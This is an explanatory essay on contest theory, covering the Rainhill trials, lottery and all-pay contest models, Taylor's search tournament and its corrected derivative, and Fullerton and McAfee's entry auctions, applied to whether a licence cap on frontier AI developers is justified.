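# How many contestants a contest designer should admit, and what this implies for capping the number of frontier AI developers

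## What a research contest is and what its sponsor may want from it

A research tournament is a contest with a deadline in which the best innovation submitted wins a prize. The Liverpool and Manchester Railway held one at Rainhill in October 1829, when its line was nearly complete, and offered £500 for "the most improved locomotive engine". The conditions, reprinted in The Peel Web's *The Rainhill Trials, 1829*, required an engine of six tons to pull twenty tons along level track at ten miles per hour, with a boiler pressure of at most fifty pounds per square inch. The company would pay no more than £550 for an engine it accepted, and owners had to take back any engine it did not approve. Ten engines entered and five were ready on the day, but only George and Robert Stephenson's Rocket met the requirements.

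Fullerton, Linster and colleagues (1999), in *Acquisition Reform*, credit the trials with starting the golden age of steam and list later contests for refrigerators, digital television and military aircraft. In 1991 the US Air Force chose a new fighter by a "fly-off" between rival designs. The prize was the production contract, then estimated to be worth more than $90 billion.

Every such sponsor must decide how many competitors to admit. The railway let anyone enter. Economists who have modelled the choice often conclude that a sponsor does better with a small field, sometimes with only two contestants. That conclusion might support a licence cap, meaning a legal limit on how many developers may build frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose AI systems of the day). Whether it does depends first on what the sponsor wants, and then on what the models assume.

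### Why offer a prize at all

A buyer can ordinarily pay for either work or results, but both are difficult with research. The buyer cannot see how hard an engineer is thinking, so a monthly wage pays for the engineer's time regardless of effort. Paying for results requires someone who can enforce the agreement, and in *Digging for Golden Carrots*, Taylor (1995) assumes that a court cannot verify what the research has produced.

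If the railway had promised a single engineer £500 for "a much improved engine", the directors could have kept their money by calling the finished engine a poor one, and a court would have had trouble proving them wrong. An engineer who foresaw this would not have worked very hard. A prize that the directors must pay to somebody solves this problem. A court can check that they paid, and they gain nothing by passing over the best engine, because that is the one they want to run.

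At Rainhill, anyone with a scale and a watch could check a locomotive's weight and speed, but not whether it was the "most improved". The *Mechanics' Magazine* of 17 October 1829 (reproduced in Spartacus Educational's *Rainhill Trials*) complained that the judges could only report to the directors, who kept the decision for themselves, and that it was hard to tell what all the tests of merit had been.

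Contests have other advantages. *Economic Contests* (O'Keeffe, Viscusi and Zeckhauser, 1984) points out that ranking performances usually takes less work than measuring them. A judge looking for the best essay in a pile, for example, need not read the weak ones carefully. A contest also helps when nobody knows beforehand what good performance looks like, since contestants can be judged against each other. The paper also warns that a contest may draw out the wrong amount of effort or attract the wrong people. The number of contestants affects both problems.

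### The terms

Duffy, Matros and Valencia define contests as games in which the participants' choices of effort affect their chances of winning a prize. The participants are called contestants, n is their number, and P is the prize. Effort is costly work that raises a contestant's chance of winning, and the contestant pays for it whether or not it wins, as the losers at Rainhill did. Rent is a contestant's expected gain from taking part, which is its chance of winning times the prize, minus the cost of its effort. Under free entry anyone may take part, so contestants keep joining until one more would expect no gain.

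An equilibrium is a set of choices in which no contestant could do better by changing its own effort, given what the others are doing. The models below, like most in this literature, assume that contestants reach an equilibrium.

A sponsor may also charge contestants an entry fee. Che and Gale (2000), in *Optimal Design of Research Contests*, mention that a buyer of something like a weapons system may be unable to do this because of legal restrictions or the risk of bankrupting suppliers.

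### Four aims

"The best contest" can mean at least four things. A teacher who grades on a curve wants high effort per contestant, because each student is supposed to study. A firm with a sales contest wants high total effort, because it benefits from the losers' sales as well as the winner's. *The all-pay auction with complete information* (Baye, Kovenock and de Vries, 1996) gives another example of the second aim, in which a regulator personally keeps what every firm spends on lobbying.

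The railway needed neither of these. It was going to run its trains with the engine it chose, so the work that had gone into the others was of little use to it. It wanted the best submission, and since the directors were spending the company's money, they presumably cared about the value of the best submission minus what they paid for it. Fullerton and colleagues put this last aim the other way round, as getting research of a given quality at the lowest possible cost.

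These aims can conflict even in very simple models, as two examples show. In both, the contestants are identical and each unit of effort costs £1.

### The lottery contest

In a lottery contest, also called a Tullock contest after the economist Gordon Tullock, a contestant's chance of winning equals its share of total effort. Effort works like raffle tickets at £1 each. Take a contestant who spends x while all the others together spend Y. Its expected gain is

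P·x/(x + Y) − x.

One more pound of effort raises a contestant's expected prize by P·Y/(x + Y)², and the contestant keeps spending until this gain falls to one pound. Identical contestants spend the same amount in equilibrium, so Y = (n − 1)x, and the condition becomes P(n − 1)/(n²x) = 1. Each contestant therefore spends P(n − 1)/n², and together they spend P(n − 1)/n. Each contestant's expected prize is P/n, so after paying for its effort it keeps a rent of P/n².

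With a prize of £500, two contestants spend £125 each, three spend £111 each and ten spend £45 each. Each extra rival lowers the other contestants' chances of winning, so they put in less effort, which is called the discouragement effect. Total effort still rises, from £250 to £333 to £450, because the number of contestants grows faster than individual effort shrinks.

The gains in total effort shrink quickly as contestants are added. The third contestant adds £83 to the total and the tenth adds less than £6. A lone contestant wins whatever it does, so it makes no effort. *Guiding Worker Self-Selection in Crowdsourcing Contests* (2026) uses both facts to work out how an online platform should divide its workers among several contests with equal prizes. If there are at least two workers but no more than two per available contest, total effort is highest when they compete in pairs, with one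 group of three if the number is odd. So a sponsor who cares only about total effort can still want only two contestants per contest if contestants are scarce and it has other prizes to offer.

Under free entry, contestants join as long as they expect to cover their costs. Suppose that taking part costs £5, before any spending on effort. With ten contestants, each has a rent of £5 before that cost, which is just enough to cover it. An eleventh would expect about £4 and stay out. The ten spend £450 on effort and £50 on taking part, which uses up the whole prize.

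### The all-pay auction

Luck plays a large part in who wins the lottery. In an all-pay auction, the contestant with the highest effort always wins, and every contestant pays for its own effort. Baye and colleagues note that the lottery becomes the all-pay auction if one raises each effort to some power before computing the shares and lets that power grow without limit.

No contestant can settle on a predictable effort in this game, because a rival who foresaw it would go slightly higher and take the prize. In equilibrium contestants choose at random from a range between zero and P. Let G(x) be the probability that a given contestant's effort is x or less. An effort of x then beats all n − 1 rivals with probability G(x)^(n−1). A contestant will only randomise among efforts that give it the same expected gain, and an effort close to zero costs almost nothing and almost never wins, so that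 common gain must be zero:

P·G(x)^(n−1) − x = 0, which gives G(x) = (x/P)^(1/(n−1)).

Someone always receives P and the contestants gain nothing on average, so their total effort must average P, however many of them there are.

The highest effort is x or less only if all n efforts are, which has probability G(x)^n = (x/P)^(n/(n−1)). The average highest effort is the area above the graph of this probability between x = 0 and x = P, which is P − P(n − 1)/(2n − 1) = Pn/(2n − 1).

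The table puts the two models side by side. All figures are shares of the prize, and those for the all-pay auction are averages.

| Contestants | Lottery: effort of each | Lottery: total effort | All-pay: effort of each | All-pay: total effort | All-pay: highest effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| n | (n − 1)/n² | (n − 1)/n | 1/n | 1 | n/(2n − 1) |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| 3 | 0.22 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 1.00 | 0.60 |
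| 10 | 0.09 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.53 |

### How the answer changes with the aim

A sponsor who wants the most effort per contestant should admit two, whether the contest is a lottery contest or an all-pay auction. One who wants the most total effort should admit as many as possible to a lottery contest, but in an all-pay auction the number makes no difference. If a submission's quality equals the effort put into it, a sponsor of an all-pay auction who wants the best submission should admit only two, though the loss from admitting more is fairly mild. Going from two contestants to ten cuts the average effort by four fifths but the highest effort by only about a fifth, because the highest of ten random efforts is still quite large even when most are small.

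Even that loss is not certain. With three or more identical contestants, Baye and colleagues find a continuum of other equilibria, in which some contestants make no effort part or all of the time. At the extreme, two compete and the third never tries, so the highest effort averages 0.67 of the prize, just as if the sponsor had admitted only two. In this model, a limit of two therefore rules out the worse equilibria, but a sponsor who sets no limit might still get the same result.

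The table has no column for the best submission in the lottery contest because the model doesn't specify how effort turns into quality. One natural reading is that each pound buys an independent try at the innovation and the best try wins. Every try is then equally likely to be the best, so a contestant's chance of winning is its share of the tries, as in the lottery. On this reading, the best submission improves with the total number of tries, and a larger field helps. In the all-pay auction, where quality is effort and luck plays no part, a larger field hurts. Much of the disagreement over how many contestants to admit is about which of these models is closer to how research works.

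The sponsor may also care how much it pays. In a lottery contest, it can get the same total effort with a smaller prize if it admits more contestants. To get £450 of total effort, it must offer a prize of £900 with two contestants, £675 with three or £500 with ten. In an all-pay auction, more contestants raise the prize needed to get the same average highest effort. To get an average highest effort of £300, the sponsor must offer £450 with two contestants, £500 with three or £570 with ten.

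Entry fees change the calculation again. If the sponsor of the lottery contest can charge each contestant its full rent, the two contestants competing for £900 pay £225 each and the ten competing for £500 pay £5 each. The sponsor's net cost is £450 either way, so it no longer depends on the number of contestants. This result is specific to identical contestants, but it shows why it matters so much whether a sponsor can charge for entry.

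The sponsor's aims can also conflict when contestants differ in ability. In *Optimal Contest Design with Entry Restriction*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) study a sponsor who shortlists the ablest applicants and divides a fixed budget into prizes. To maximise the highest individual effort, the sponsor should shortlist two applicants and give the whole budget to the winner. To maximise total effort, when costs are proportional to effort, the sponsor should expand the shortlist in proportion to the number of applicants, up to about 32 per cent of a large pool, and give equal prizes to everyone on it except the last-placed contestant. With a thousand applicants, the best shortlist could therefore be two or around three hundred, depending on the aim. The model assumes that the sponsor knows every applicant's ability from the registration papers, which is a strong assumption for research.

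If a sponsor wants an innovation, has to pay for it, and can set both the prize and the number of contestants, how many should it admit? Taylor studies this question, as do Fullerton and McAfee (1999) in *Auctioning Entry into Tournaments* and Che and Gale (2003) in the published version of *Optimal Design of Research Contests*. Their answers rest on different assumptions about how effort becomes quality, whether some contestants have lower costs than others, and whether the sponsor can charge for entry.

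## Taylor's model: contestants who search until they are satisfied

In the lottery contest and the all-pay auction, contestants choose their effort and then wait for the result. Research seldom works this way. An engineer who builds a boiler finds out fairly soon whether it is any good, and may stop if it is very good. Taylor built his 1995 model around this decision to stop or continue, and concluded that a sponsor should limit entry. In 2026, two groups of economists found an error in his reasoning, but his conclusion has held up better.

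### The rules of the tournament

The sponsor first announces a prize P, sets an entry fee and decides how many firms, n, to admit. The firms then have k periods before the deadline. In each period a firm may pay c for one draw, meaning one attempt at the innovation, whose quality is random. The cost and the quality distribution are the same for all firms and known to everyone. A firm sees its own draws but not its rivals', and it learns nothing from one attempt that would improve the next. It can submit a draw from any period, which economists call search with recall, so it submits its best one at the deadline. The best submission wins P.

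To keep the Rainhill prize, suppose that P is £500, that a trial engine costs £25 to build, and that the deadline leaves time for two of them. (The £25 and the limit of two are invented.)

Taylor shows that this tournament has only one equilibrium, in which every firm uses the same stopping threshold. A firm stops as soon as it holds an innovation of at least that quality, and otherwise keeps drawing until time runs out. The threshold doesn't fall near the deadline, as it would if firms could lose a draw by passing it over. With recall, a firm keeps its best result when it draws again, so it only has to decide whether one more draw is worth c. Once another draw isn't worth c, it never will be, because the firm's best result can't get worse.

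### Where the threshold lies

*Search Contests* (Ozdenoren and Erkurt, 2026) measures the threshold by its quantile a, the share of possible draws that fall below it. If a is 0.8, a firm stops searching once it has an engine better than 80 per cent of the engines it might have built.

If a firm stops with its best engine exactly at the threshold, it wins only if every rival finishes below the threshold. Each of the n−1 rivals finishes below only if all k of its draws do, which has probability a^k, so the firm wins with probability a^(k(n−1)).

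If the firm draws again, it has a chance of 1 − a of getting past the threshold. At least one of the n firms gets past with probability 1 − a^(kn), and the winner is then one of those that did. The firms are identical, so each has a probability of (1 − a^(kn))/n of getting past the threshold and winning. Any one firm gets past with probability 1 − a^k, so the chance of winning for a firm that is past the threshold is (1 − a^(kn))/n divided by 1 − a^k.

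At the threshold the firm must be indifferent between stopping and drawing again, so the cost of a draw, as a share of the prize, equals the improvement in its chance of winning:

c/P = (1 − a)·[(1 − a^(kn))/(n(1 − a^k)) − a^(k(n−1))].

This holds as long as nc is less than P, so that the prize would more than cover one draw for every firm. With two firms and two draws, the right-hand side simplifies to (1 − a)²(1 + a)/2. At £25 a draw, c/P is 0.05 and a is about 0.76. A firm whose first draw is at this threshold wins 58 per cent of the time if it stops. If it draws again, it has a 24 per cent chance of raising that to 79 per cent on average, which is worth 5 per cent of the prize, or £25, the cost of the draw.

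Ozdenoren and Erkurt point out that the quantile depends only on the number of firms, the number of draws and the ratio of cost to prize, not on the distribution of quality. A sponsor can therefore predict how many engines the firms will build without knowing how good engines tend to be. The sponsor needs the distribution only to work out what the winning engine will be worth.

### What the entry fee does

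With two firms in the contest, each builds 1.76 engines on average and spends £44. Each has an even chance of winning £500, so its rent is £250 − £44 = £206. Rents are this large because the deadline gives each firm time to build only two engines, which limits how much it can spend.

The sponsor can recover the firms' rent through the entry fee. A firm pays the fee before its first draw and can't get it back, so the fee doesn't affect when the firm stops. Each firm will pay up to its rent to take part. Two fees of £206 bring in £412, which reduces the sponsor's net cost for the prize to £88, the same amount the two firms spend on building engines. Ozdenoren and Erkurt note that the sponsor's interest is then the same as society's, since both want to maximize the value of the best innovation minus the cost of the draws.

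A sponsor who can charge fees can therefore use the prize just to set the threshold. A bigger prize makes firms hold out for a better result, and the fee returns to the sponsor whatever part of the increase they don't spend. According to Fullerton and colleagues, Taylor proved that limiting the number of firms and charging an entry fee can together produce an efficient amount of research. The government wouldn't need to supervise the firms' work, and Fullerton and colleagues say this could be a large saving for the US Department of Defense.

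### Why the sponsor aims low

Suppose an engine's value to the railway is equally likely to be anything from £0 to £1,000. If the railway built its own engines, one at a time, it would stop when another was no longer worth £25. If its best engine so far is worth £x, the next one is better with probability (1,000 − x)/1,000, and the average improvement when it is better is £(1,000 − x)/2. The expected gain from another engine is the product of the two, which falls to £25 when the best engine is worth about £776. This is the first-best quality, the standard a well-informed single searcher would apply.

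Two firms in a tournament can't apply this rule as well, because neither knows what the other has found. If a firm with an engine worth £776 builds another, the new engine may be better than its own but not its rival's, and the railway will run only one of them. Averaged over what the rival may have, the extra engine is worth about £18 to the railway and costs £25. The best threshold for the pair is about £731. A prize of £398 produces that threshold, and a fee of £156 from each firm reduces the railway's net payment to about £87.

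Taylor describes the best tournament as balancing the probability of exceeding the first-best quality against the probability of falling short of it. In the example, both firms are willing to settle for an engine worth less than £776, but the better of the two engines is worth more than that about 62 per cent of the time. Ozdenoren and Erkurt summarise his advice as "aim short".

They also find that the best prize would stay the same if every possible engine became £100 more valuable, because the gain from building another would not change. A better chance of an exceptional engine does raise the best prize, even if the average engine is no better.

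### The missing term

Taylor objects to free entry on the grounds that each researcher's effort falls as the number of contestants grows. After his Proposition 3, he says that the threshold always falls when the sponsor admits another contestant. Ozdenoren and Erkurt trace the error in this claim to equation A5 of his technical appendix, where he works out how the threshold changes with the number of contestants. His derivative accounts for the smaller chance of winning in a larger field, but it omits that the best result among a firm's rivals also tends to be better when there are more of them, which makes it riskier to stop at the threshold.

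Suppose a third firm joins the two that are building engines at £25 each, and the first two initially keep their old threshold of 0.76. A firm that stops at the threshold now wins only if both rivals fall short, so its chance of winning drops from 58 to 34 per cent. The chance for a firm past the threshold drops less, from 79 to 64 per cent. The gap between the two grows from 21 points to 30, which makes another engine worth £36 to a firm at the threshold, well above its cost. So the firms become choosier, and the equilibrium threshold rises to about 0.81.

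If each engine instead costs £125, two firms would set a threshold of only 0.40. A firm that stops at that level wins 16 per cent of the time, and a firm past it wins 58 per cent. When a third firm enters, these chances fall to 3 and 40 per cent. Because the gap is narrower, another engine is now worth £110, which is less than it costs, so the firms lower their threshold to about 0.30.

Ozdenoren and Erkurt call the two forces the discouragement effect, which is familiar from the lottery contest, and the selectivity effect, which works in the opposite direction. With another rival in the contest, a firm that would earn a rent by stopping at the threshold is less sure of keeping it, so it searches harder.

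With two draws and three firms, the right-hand side of the equilibrium condition is (1 − a)²(1 + a)(1 + 2a²)/3. The effects cancel when a is one half, where this expression and the two-firm version both equal 3/16. A third contestant therefore raises the threshold if a draw costs less than 3/16 of the prize (£94 in the example) and lowers it if a draw costs more.

The selectivity effect is harder to get when firms are allowed more draws, because each draw must cost less. Whatever k is, the third firm raises the threshold only if each of the first two had more than one chance in four of never reaching it. With ten draws, the cost must be less than about £24 per draw, and with a hundred draws, less than £2.60. It may be more natural to consider the total cost of using every permitted draw. The third firm makes the others search harder if this total is less than three eighths of the prize when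 there are two draws, or less than roughly half of it when there are many.

### A rise followed by a fall

Ozdenoren and Erkurt prove that the threshold can rise for a while as firms join, but once it starts to fall, it never rises again. How selective a firm is depends on its rents, because a firm that would lose nothing by stopping has no rents to protect, and each new firm reduces the rents of the others. The following figures come from solving their condition for the original case, with a prize of £500, a cost of £25 per draw and at most two draws.

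| Contestants | Threshold (quantile) | Draws per contestant | Rent of each | Total spent on draws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.76 | 1.76 | £206 | £88 |
| 3 | 0.81 | 1.81 | £121 | £136 |
| 6 | 0.84 | 1.84 | £37 | £277 |
| 10 | 0.81 | 1.81 | £5 | £453 |
| 15 | 0.33 | 1.33 | under £1 | £500 |
| 19 | 0.05 | 1.05 | under £1 | £500 |

The threshold is highest with six firms. It is only slightly lower with ten, when each firm still has about £5 of rent, but it falls sharply after that. With nineteen firms, each will accept almost any engine, and nearly all of them build one and stop.

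The algebra behind this is fairly compact. Write f for a^k, the probability that a given firm never reaches the threshold. Ozdenoren and Erkurt show that a firm's rent is

V = P·[f^(n−1)(1 − f) + f^n/n].

A firm's rent consists of the prize it collects when it alone passes the threshold and its share of the prize when every firm misses. So all of its rent comes from contests in which no rival reaches the threshold. In every other contest, the firm can expect to win no more than it spends on searching.

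The direction in which the threshold moves as n increases depends on the sign of

V·ln(1/f) − (P/n²)·(1 − f^n).

The term on the right is the dilution of the prize among more claimants, which Taylor included. The term on the left, which he omitted, is proportional to the rent. With two firms in the example, the omitted term is 112 and the dilution term is 83, so the threshold is rising. With ten firms, the terms are 2 and 5, so it is falling.

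Ozdenoren and Erkurt report that Brookins, Usvitskiy and Taylor independently found the same omission in a June 2026 working paper, *The neglected encouragement effect in small-scale research tournaments*. This is apparently the same Taylor who wrote the 1995 paper, now correcting his own work. Their model runs in continuous time, with discoveries arriving at random moments, and is the limit of the other model as the number of draws becomes very large and each draw costs very little. They also find a single peak, and the number of firms at the peak falls towards one as the contest gets longer. Taylor's original claim is therefore right in a long contest for any realistic number of firms.

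The selectivity effect does not depend on recall either. Suppose firms compete by hiring instead of building, and a candidate turned away by a firm takes another job. Ozdenoren and Erkurt find the same rise and fall when each firm can see two candidates. With three candidates, they show that an extra rival makes firms choosier if interviews are cheap. The shape for more than three candidates is an open problem.

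### No limit on draws

Taylor's firms face a deadline. Without one, every firm that wants to reach the threshold eventually does, so a firm that stops exactly at the threshold is certain to lose. A firm past the threshold wins with probability 1/n, and the equilibrium condition becomes very simple:

1 − a = nc/P.

The left-hand side is the probability that a firm accepts a given draw, which is proportional to the number of firms. Each firm makes P/(nc) draws on average and spends P/n on them, so together the firms spend P and earn no rents, however many there are, just as in the all-pay auction. An entry fee would therefore raise no money, and selectivity has no effect, so only discouragement remains.

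With the £500 prize and £25 draws, two firms each accept one engine in ten and build ten on average. Ten firms each accept one engine in two and build two on average. The expected total is twenty engines in both cases, so the number of engines alone gives the railway no reason to prefer two firms or ten.

It does care. An accepted engine is equally likely to fall anywhere above the threshold, so the best of n accepted engines has an expected quantile of

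1 − (n/(n + 1))·(c/P).

This is 0.967 for two firms, 0.963 for three and 0.955 for ten. Two firms do better because each can see its own results, so it continues after a failure and stops after a success. Ten firms waste more effort because they can't see each other's results. Several may still be working on ordinary engines after another firm has built one that none of them will beat.

A small field has the advantage at every level of quality, not just in the average quantile, so the result holds even for a sponsor who cares mainly about rare and extremely valuable results. The probability that the best submission falls outside the top s·c/P of the distribution is (1 − s/n)^n, for any s up to n, and this rises with n. In the example, the probability that no firm produces an engine in the top 5 per cent is 25 per cent with two firms, 30 per cent with three and 35 per cent with ten. Two firms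 therefore give the railway a better prospect than any larger number at the same prize, whatever engines of each quality are worth. Ozdenoren and Erkurt prove the result by comparing fields that spend the same total amount, and they show that it still holds when the sponsor picks the best prize for each number of firms. A single firm would be no use, because it could submit its first engine and collect the £500.

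Their proof concerns the equilibrium in which all firms behave alike. With three or more firms and unlimited draws, there are also equilibria in which some firms set a lower threshold and earn nothing while the rest search harder and earn a rent. Ozdenoren and Erkurt regard these as fragile. If an active firm occasionally submitted something poor by mistake, a passive firm would want to raise its own threshold, and the original strategies would no longer be an equilibrium.

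### Students as researchers

This assumes that firms can find the equilibrium threshold, which takes a fair amount of calculation. Fullerton and colleagues tested whether people come close to it by having 103 undergraduates from social science classes at the University of New Mexico play research tournaments on computers.

Each draw was a number from 0 to 999, all equally likely. In each round the computer placed each student in a new group and gave the student enough "francs" to pay for a draw in every period. The students knew the price of a draw, the maximum number of draws and the size of the group. The highest number in each group won the prize, and at the end the students exchanged their prizes and unspent francs for dollars. The five treatments varied the number of competitors, the maximum number of draws and the prize.

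Most students used some kind of stopping threshold, but some stopped well before the predicted point and others went well past it. These differences largely cancelled out. In every comparison between treatments, the average winning number and the share of the prize that students spent on draws moved in the direction the theory predicted. The threshold that would have produced the observed number of draws was close to the prediction in four of the five treatments.

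The exception was a long tournament with many players. Fullerton and colleagues attribute this to differences between students. When there were only two periods, the keen students had no time to make up for those who did little, and total research fell below the prediction. In longer tournaments with several competitors, they had plenty of time, and total research sometimes exceeded the efficient amount. Fullerton and colleagues warn that sponsors of such contests might drive some of their research firms into bankruptcy. They expect the problem to correct itself eventually, as firms learn to search less or leave the market, though a sponsor may not want to lose its suppliers.

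This is decent evidence for the contestants' side of the model. The predictions came from the equilibrium thresholds, which Taylor got right, so the error about how they change with n does not undermine the test. However, the students had an easier job than any research firm, because they knew the exact distribution of results and all paid the same price. The authors themselves call these assumptions simplistic. Their estimates of the thresholds also leave out rounds in which a student made no draws, which makes the students look a little more willing to draw than they were. Nobody played the sponsor, so the experiment does not test whether a sponsor could find the right prize, fee and number of firms.

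### What is left of the case against free entry

Taylor's conclusion that effort per contestant is lower under free entry than in a small field still holds. Firms keep joining until the prize barely covers the cost of one draw for each of them, and by then the threshold at which they stop searching has fallen almost to zero. At any positive cost per draw, the field eventually becomes large enough for discouragement to be the dominant effect.

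It doesn't follow that fewer firms are always better. If draws are few and cheap, cutting a field from six firms to two makes each remaining firm search less. The sponsor of a research tournament also cares more about the quality of the best engine than about the threshold. When engines cost £125, adding a third firm lowers the threshold from 0.40 to 0.30, but the expected quantile of the best engine still rises from 0.76 to 0.81, because three firms with the lower threshold build more engines in total than two with the higher one. With unlimited draws this gain disappears and two is the right number, for a reason unrelated to Taylor's derivative.

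A more basic argument against free entry doesn't depend on how the threshold moves. Under free entry, the prize determines both how many firms enter and how hard they search. A sponsor who can limit the field chooses the number of firms separately. That sponsor can always copy the free-entry outcome by admitting the same number of firms at the same prize, so it can't do worse and will usually do better. But this shows only that some limit is worth having, and that limit could be high.

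The gain may also be small. Take again the railway whose engines are worth up to £1,000, at £25 and two draws for each firm. With free entry, its best prize is just under £125, which attracts four firms and leaves the railway with £715 on average after it has paid the prize. If it can charge fees and choose the number, its best choice is three firms, and it keeps £723. Two firms with fees would leave it £709, which is slightly worse than letting everyone in. (Larger fields gain further ground when deadlines are tight and a few results are worth vastly more than the rest.)

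Even these modest gains depend on the fee. To get its £709 from two firms, the railway has to collect £156 from each in advance, though each expects to spend only £43 on building engines. It also has to know the firms' costs and be right that they are all the same.

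## Fullerton and McAfee: two contestants when costs differ and entry can be sold

In Taylor's model, every firm pays the same price for a draw, so the sponsor doesn't mind which firms it admits. Real firms have different costs, and a sponsor who wants two firms would like the best two. Fullerton and McAfee give each firm its own research cost and let the sponsor sell places in the tournament. They find that admitting two contestants costs the sponsor least if the firms' costs are suitably spread out, and that ordinary auctions may sell the places to the wrong firms.

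### Research as a number of tries

Each firm that enters pays a fixed cost γ, perhaps for a laboratory, and then chooses an amount of research z at a cost of c per unit. It chooses z before seeing any results, so unlike the firms in Taylor's model, it can't stop early after a good result. Each unit of research is like one independent try at the innovation. If a single try falls short of a given quality with probability F, then all z tries fall short with probability F^z.

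As before, the tournament is a lottery contest because tries are independent, but firms now have different costs. Firm i wins with probability z_i/Z, where z_i is its number of tries and Z is the total across all firms. A sponsor who wants a better innovation therefore wants a larger Z.

Firm i expects to gain P·z_i/Z − c_i·z_i − γ. It does more research until another unit is worth only what it costs:

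P(Z − z_i)/Z² = c_i.

Adding up this condition over the n firms that do any research gives P(n − 1)/Z on the left and the sum of their costs on the right, so

Z = P(n − 1)/(c_1 + … + c_n).

Firm i's chance of winning is then s_i = 1 − (n − 1)c_i/(c_1 + … + c_n), and its profit before the fixed cost is P·s_i², so a firm half as likely to win as another earns only a quarter as much before that cost.

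A firm does research only if this chance is positive, which requires its cost to be less than the sum of all the active firms' costs divided by n − 1. Two firms always meet this condition, however much their costs differ. A third meets it only if its cost is less than the sum of the other two. Fullerton and McAfee prove that any set of entrants has exactly one equilibrium, in which the firms with the lowest costs do research and any others do none.

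### The theorem

The sponsor charges every contestant the same entry fee. If it admits n firms, the highest fee it can charge each one is the weakest firm's profit after the fixed cost, because that firm would stay out if the fee were higher. The sponsor's net cost is the prize minus the n fees.

List the firms from cheapest to dearest and write

Δ_n = n·c_n/(c_1 + … + c_n).

Fullerton and McAfee prove that if Δ_n never falls as n grows, the net cost of obtaining any given total effort is lowest with two contestants. The full proof is in a technical appendix from September 1996, which goes with a slightly earlier version than the published article. (Its last line puts the best number of contestants at zero, evidently a misprint for two.)

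Δ_n is the cost of the weakest admitted firm divided by the average cost of all admitted firms. If the firms are identical, it is always 1. If their costs differ, the condition requires that Δ_n not fall as each weaker firm is admitted. Costs that rise by equal amounts or equal percentages from one firm to the next satisfy this.

The gaps can even shrink a little. The appendix gives a test that compares each firm only with its neighbours, with the gap between two neighbours measured as a share of the higher of their two costs. The condition holds if the second gap is at least half the first, the third at least two thirds of the second, the fourth at least three quarters of the third, and so on.

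### Where the saving comes from

With identical firms the fee takes everyone's whole profit, so the sponsor ends up paying for the research and for n fixed costs:

net cost = c·Z + n·γ.

An extra entrant then adds only its fixed cost. In the earlier lottery contest, where effort costs £1 a unit and taking part costs £5, the sponsor pays £460 net for 450 units of effort with two contestants and £500 with ten, because the eight extra contestants add £5 each.

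When firms' costs differ, admitting two firms can cost the sponsor less than admitting more, even without a fixed cost. Suppose the sponsor wants one unit of research in total, and three firms can do it for £1 million, £1.2 million and £1.5 million. These costs are invented, and the figures below come from putting them into Fullerton and McAfee's formulas with the fixed cost, γ, set to zero.

| £ million | Two contestants | Three contestants |
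|---|---|---|
| Prize | 2.20 | 1.85 |
| Fee paid by each | 0.45 | 0.07 |
| Total fees | 0.91 | 0.20 |
| Sponsor's net cost | 1.29 | 1.65 |
| Part of net cost that pays for research | 1.09 | 1.16 |
| Part of net cost left to the cheaper firms as profit | 0.20 | 0.49 |

The third firm makes the contest more competitive, so the sponsor needs a smaller prize to get the same research. But the third firm wins less than one time in five and can pay only a small fee. Since everyone pays the same fee, the other two now pay very little as well. The sponsor saves £0.35 million on the prize but loses £0.71 million in fees.

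Most of the £0.36 million increase in net cost is profit that the sponsor no longer recovers from the two better firms. Only about £0.07 million is extra research cost, which arises because a higher-cost firm now does some of the research. If the sponsor could charge each firm its own full profit, it would pay only for the research. Two contestants would then never cost more than three, whatever the firms' costs, and that comparison would not need the condition on Δ.

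The result depends heavily on the fees. If the sponsor cannot charge any, it pays £2.20 million with two contestants and £1.85 million with three, so three are cheaper. This is true well beyond the example. Without fees or fixed costs, an extra firm lowers the required prize if its cost is below the total cost of the n firms already there divided by n − 1. That is exactly the test for whether the firm would do any research, so the sponsor should welcome every firm that would bother to compete. (A fixed cost might still keep some out. The third firm in the example earns only about £66,000 before its fixed cost.)

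In the example, the sponsor has to collect about half of the entry fees before two contestants cost it less than three.

### A leader with several followers

The condition fails most naturally when one firm is well ahead and the others are close together. If the three costs are instead £1 million, £2 million and £2 million, Δ falls from 1.33 with two firms to 1.2 with three. The sponsor's cost net of fees is then £2.33 million with two contestants and £2.20 million with three.

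With only two firms, the leader wins two thirds of the time and keeps £1 million after its entry fee. Admitting a third firm reduces the amount the leader keeps to £0.8 million. It also raises the cost of the research, but by less than £0.1 million. The fees were already small because neither follower has much chance of winning. So the third firm is worth admitting unless the fixed cost is more than about £133,000 per entrant.

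The advantage need not be so large. If the first two firms have their original costs of £1 million and £1.2 million and the fixed cost is zero, a third firm is worth admitting when its cost is below about £1.22 million, but not when it is £1.5 million. The theorem therefore requires the third firm to have noticeably higher costs than the second, which a sponsor choosing among several good laboratories can't assume.

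The best number of contestants also depends on what makes one firm better than another. In *Auctioning Entry into Tournaments*, a better firm pays less for each try. In *Innovation Contests with Entry Auction* (Giebe, 2010), every firm pays the same for a try, but better firms start with expertise that counts as a number of free tries. Giebe interprets this expertise as the value of a different approach or a second opinion. Another contestant then adds a fixed cost but also brings its free tries, so the best number can be more than two.

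Suppose each contestant in the £5 contest brings expertise worth ten tries at £1 each. The net cost of 450 tries is then £440 with two contestants and £400 with ten, the reverse of the earlier ranking. Adding contestants eventually stops saving money, because later applicants bring less expertise and the fee that all the contestants pay has to fall to admit them.

### Finding the best firms

All this assumes that the lowest-cost firms enter. If the sponsor knew every firm's cost, it could simply set the right fee. Giebe points out that this takes considerable information, and that a wrong fee brings in too many contestants or too few. In the two-contestant example, the right fee is about £455,000. If the sponsor charges a little more, the second firm stays away, and the first can collect the £2.2 million prize with hardly any research.

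Free entry may not select the best firms either. Fullerton and McAfee show that there is always an equilibrium in which the lowest-cost firms enter, but there may be others in which they don't. For example, two firms with costs of £1.5 million can keep out one with a cost of £1 million if the fixed cost of entry is a quarter of the prize. The two just break even, and the third would also only break even if it joined them, so no firm gains by entering or leaving.

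The size of this kind of mistake is limited. With two entrants, a firm that stays out can have costs at most a third lower than those of a firm that enters. The limit falls to a seventh with three entrants and about one per cent with ten. Good selection therefore matters more when the field is small.

The gain from selecting well can also be large. In the shortlisting model of Liu and colleagues, where the sponsor already knows everyone's ability, effort in a winner-take-all contest does not keep growing with the number of applicants if the sponsor admits them all, but it grows in proportion to the logarithm of that number if the sponsor admits only the two ablest.

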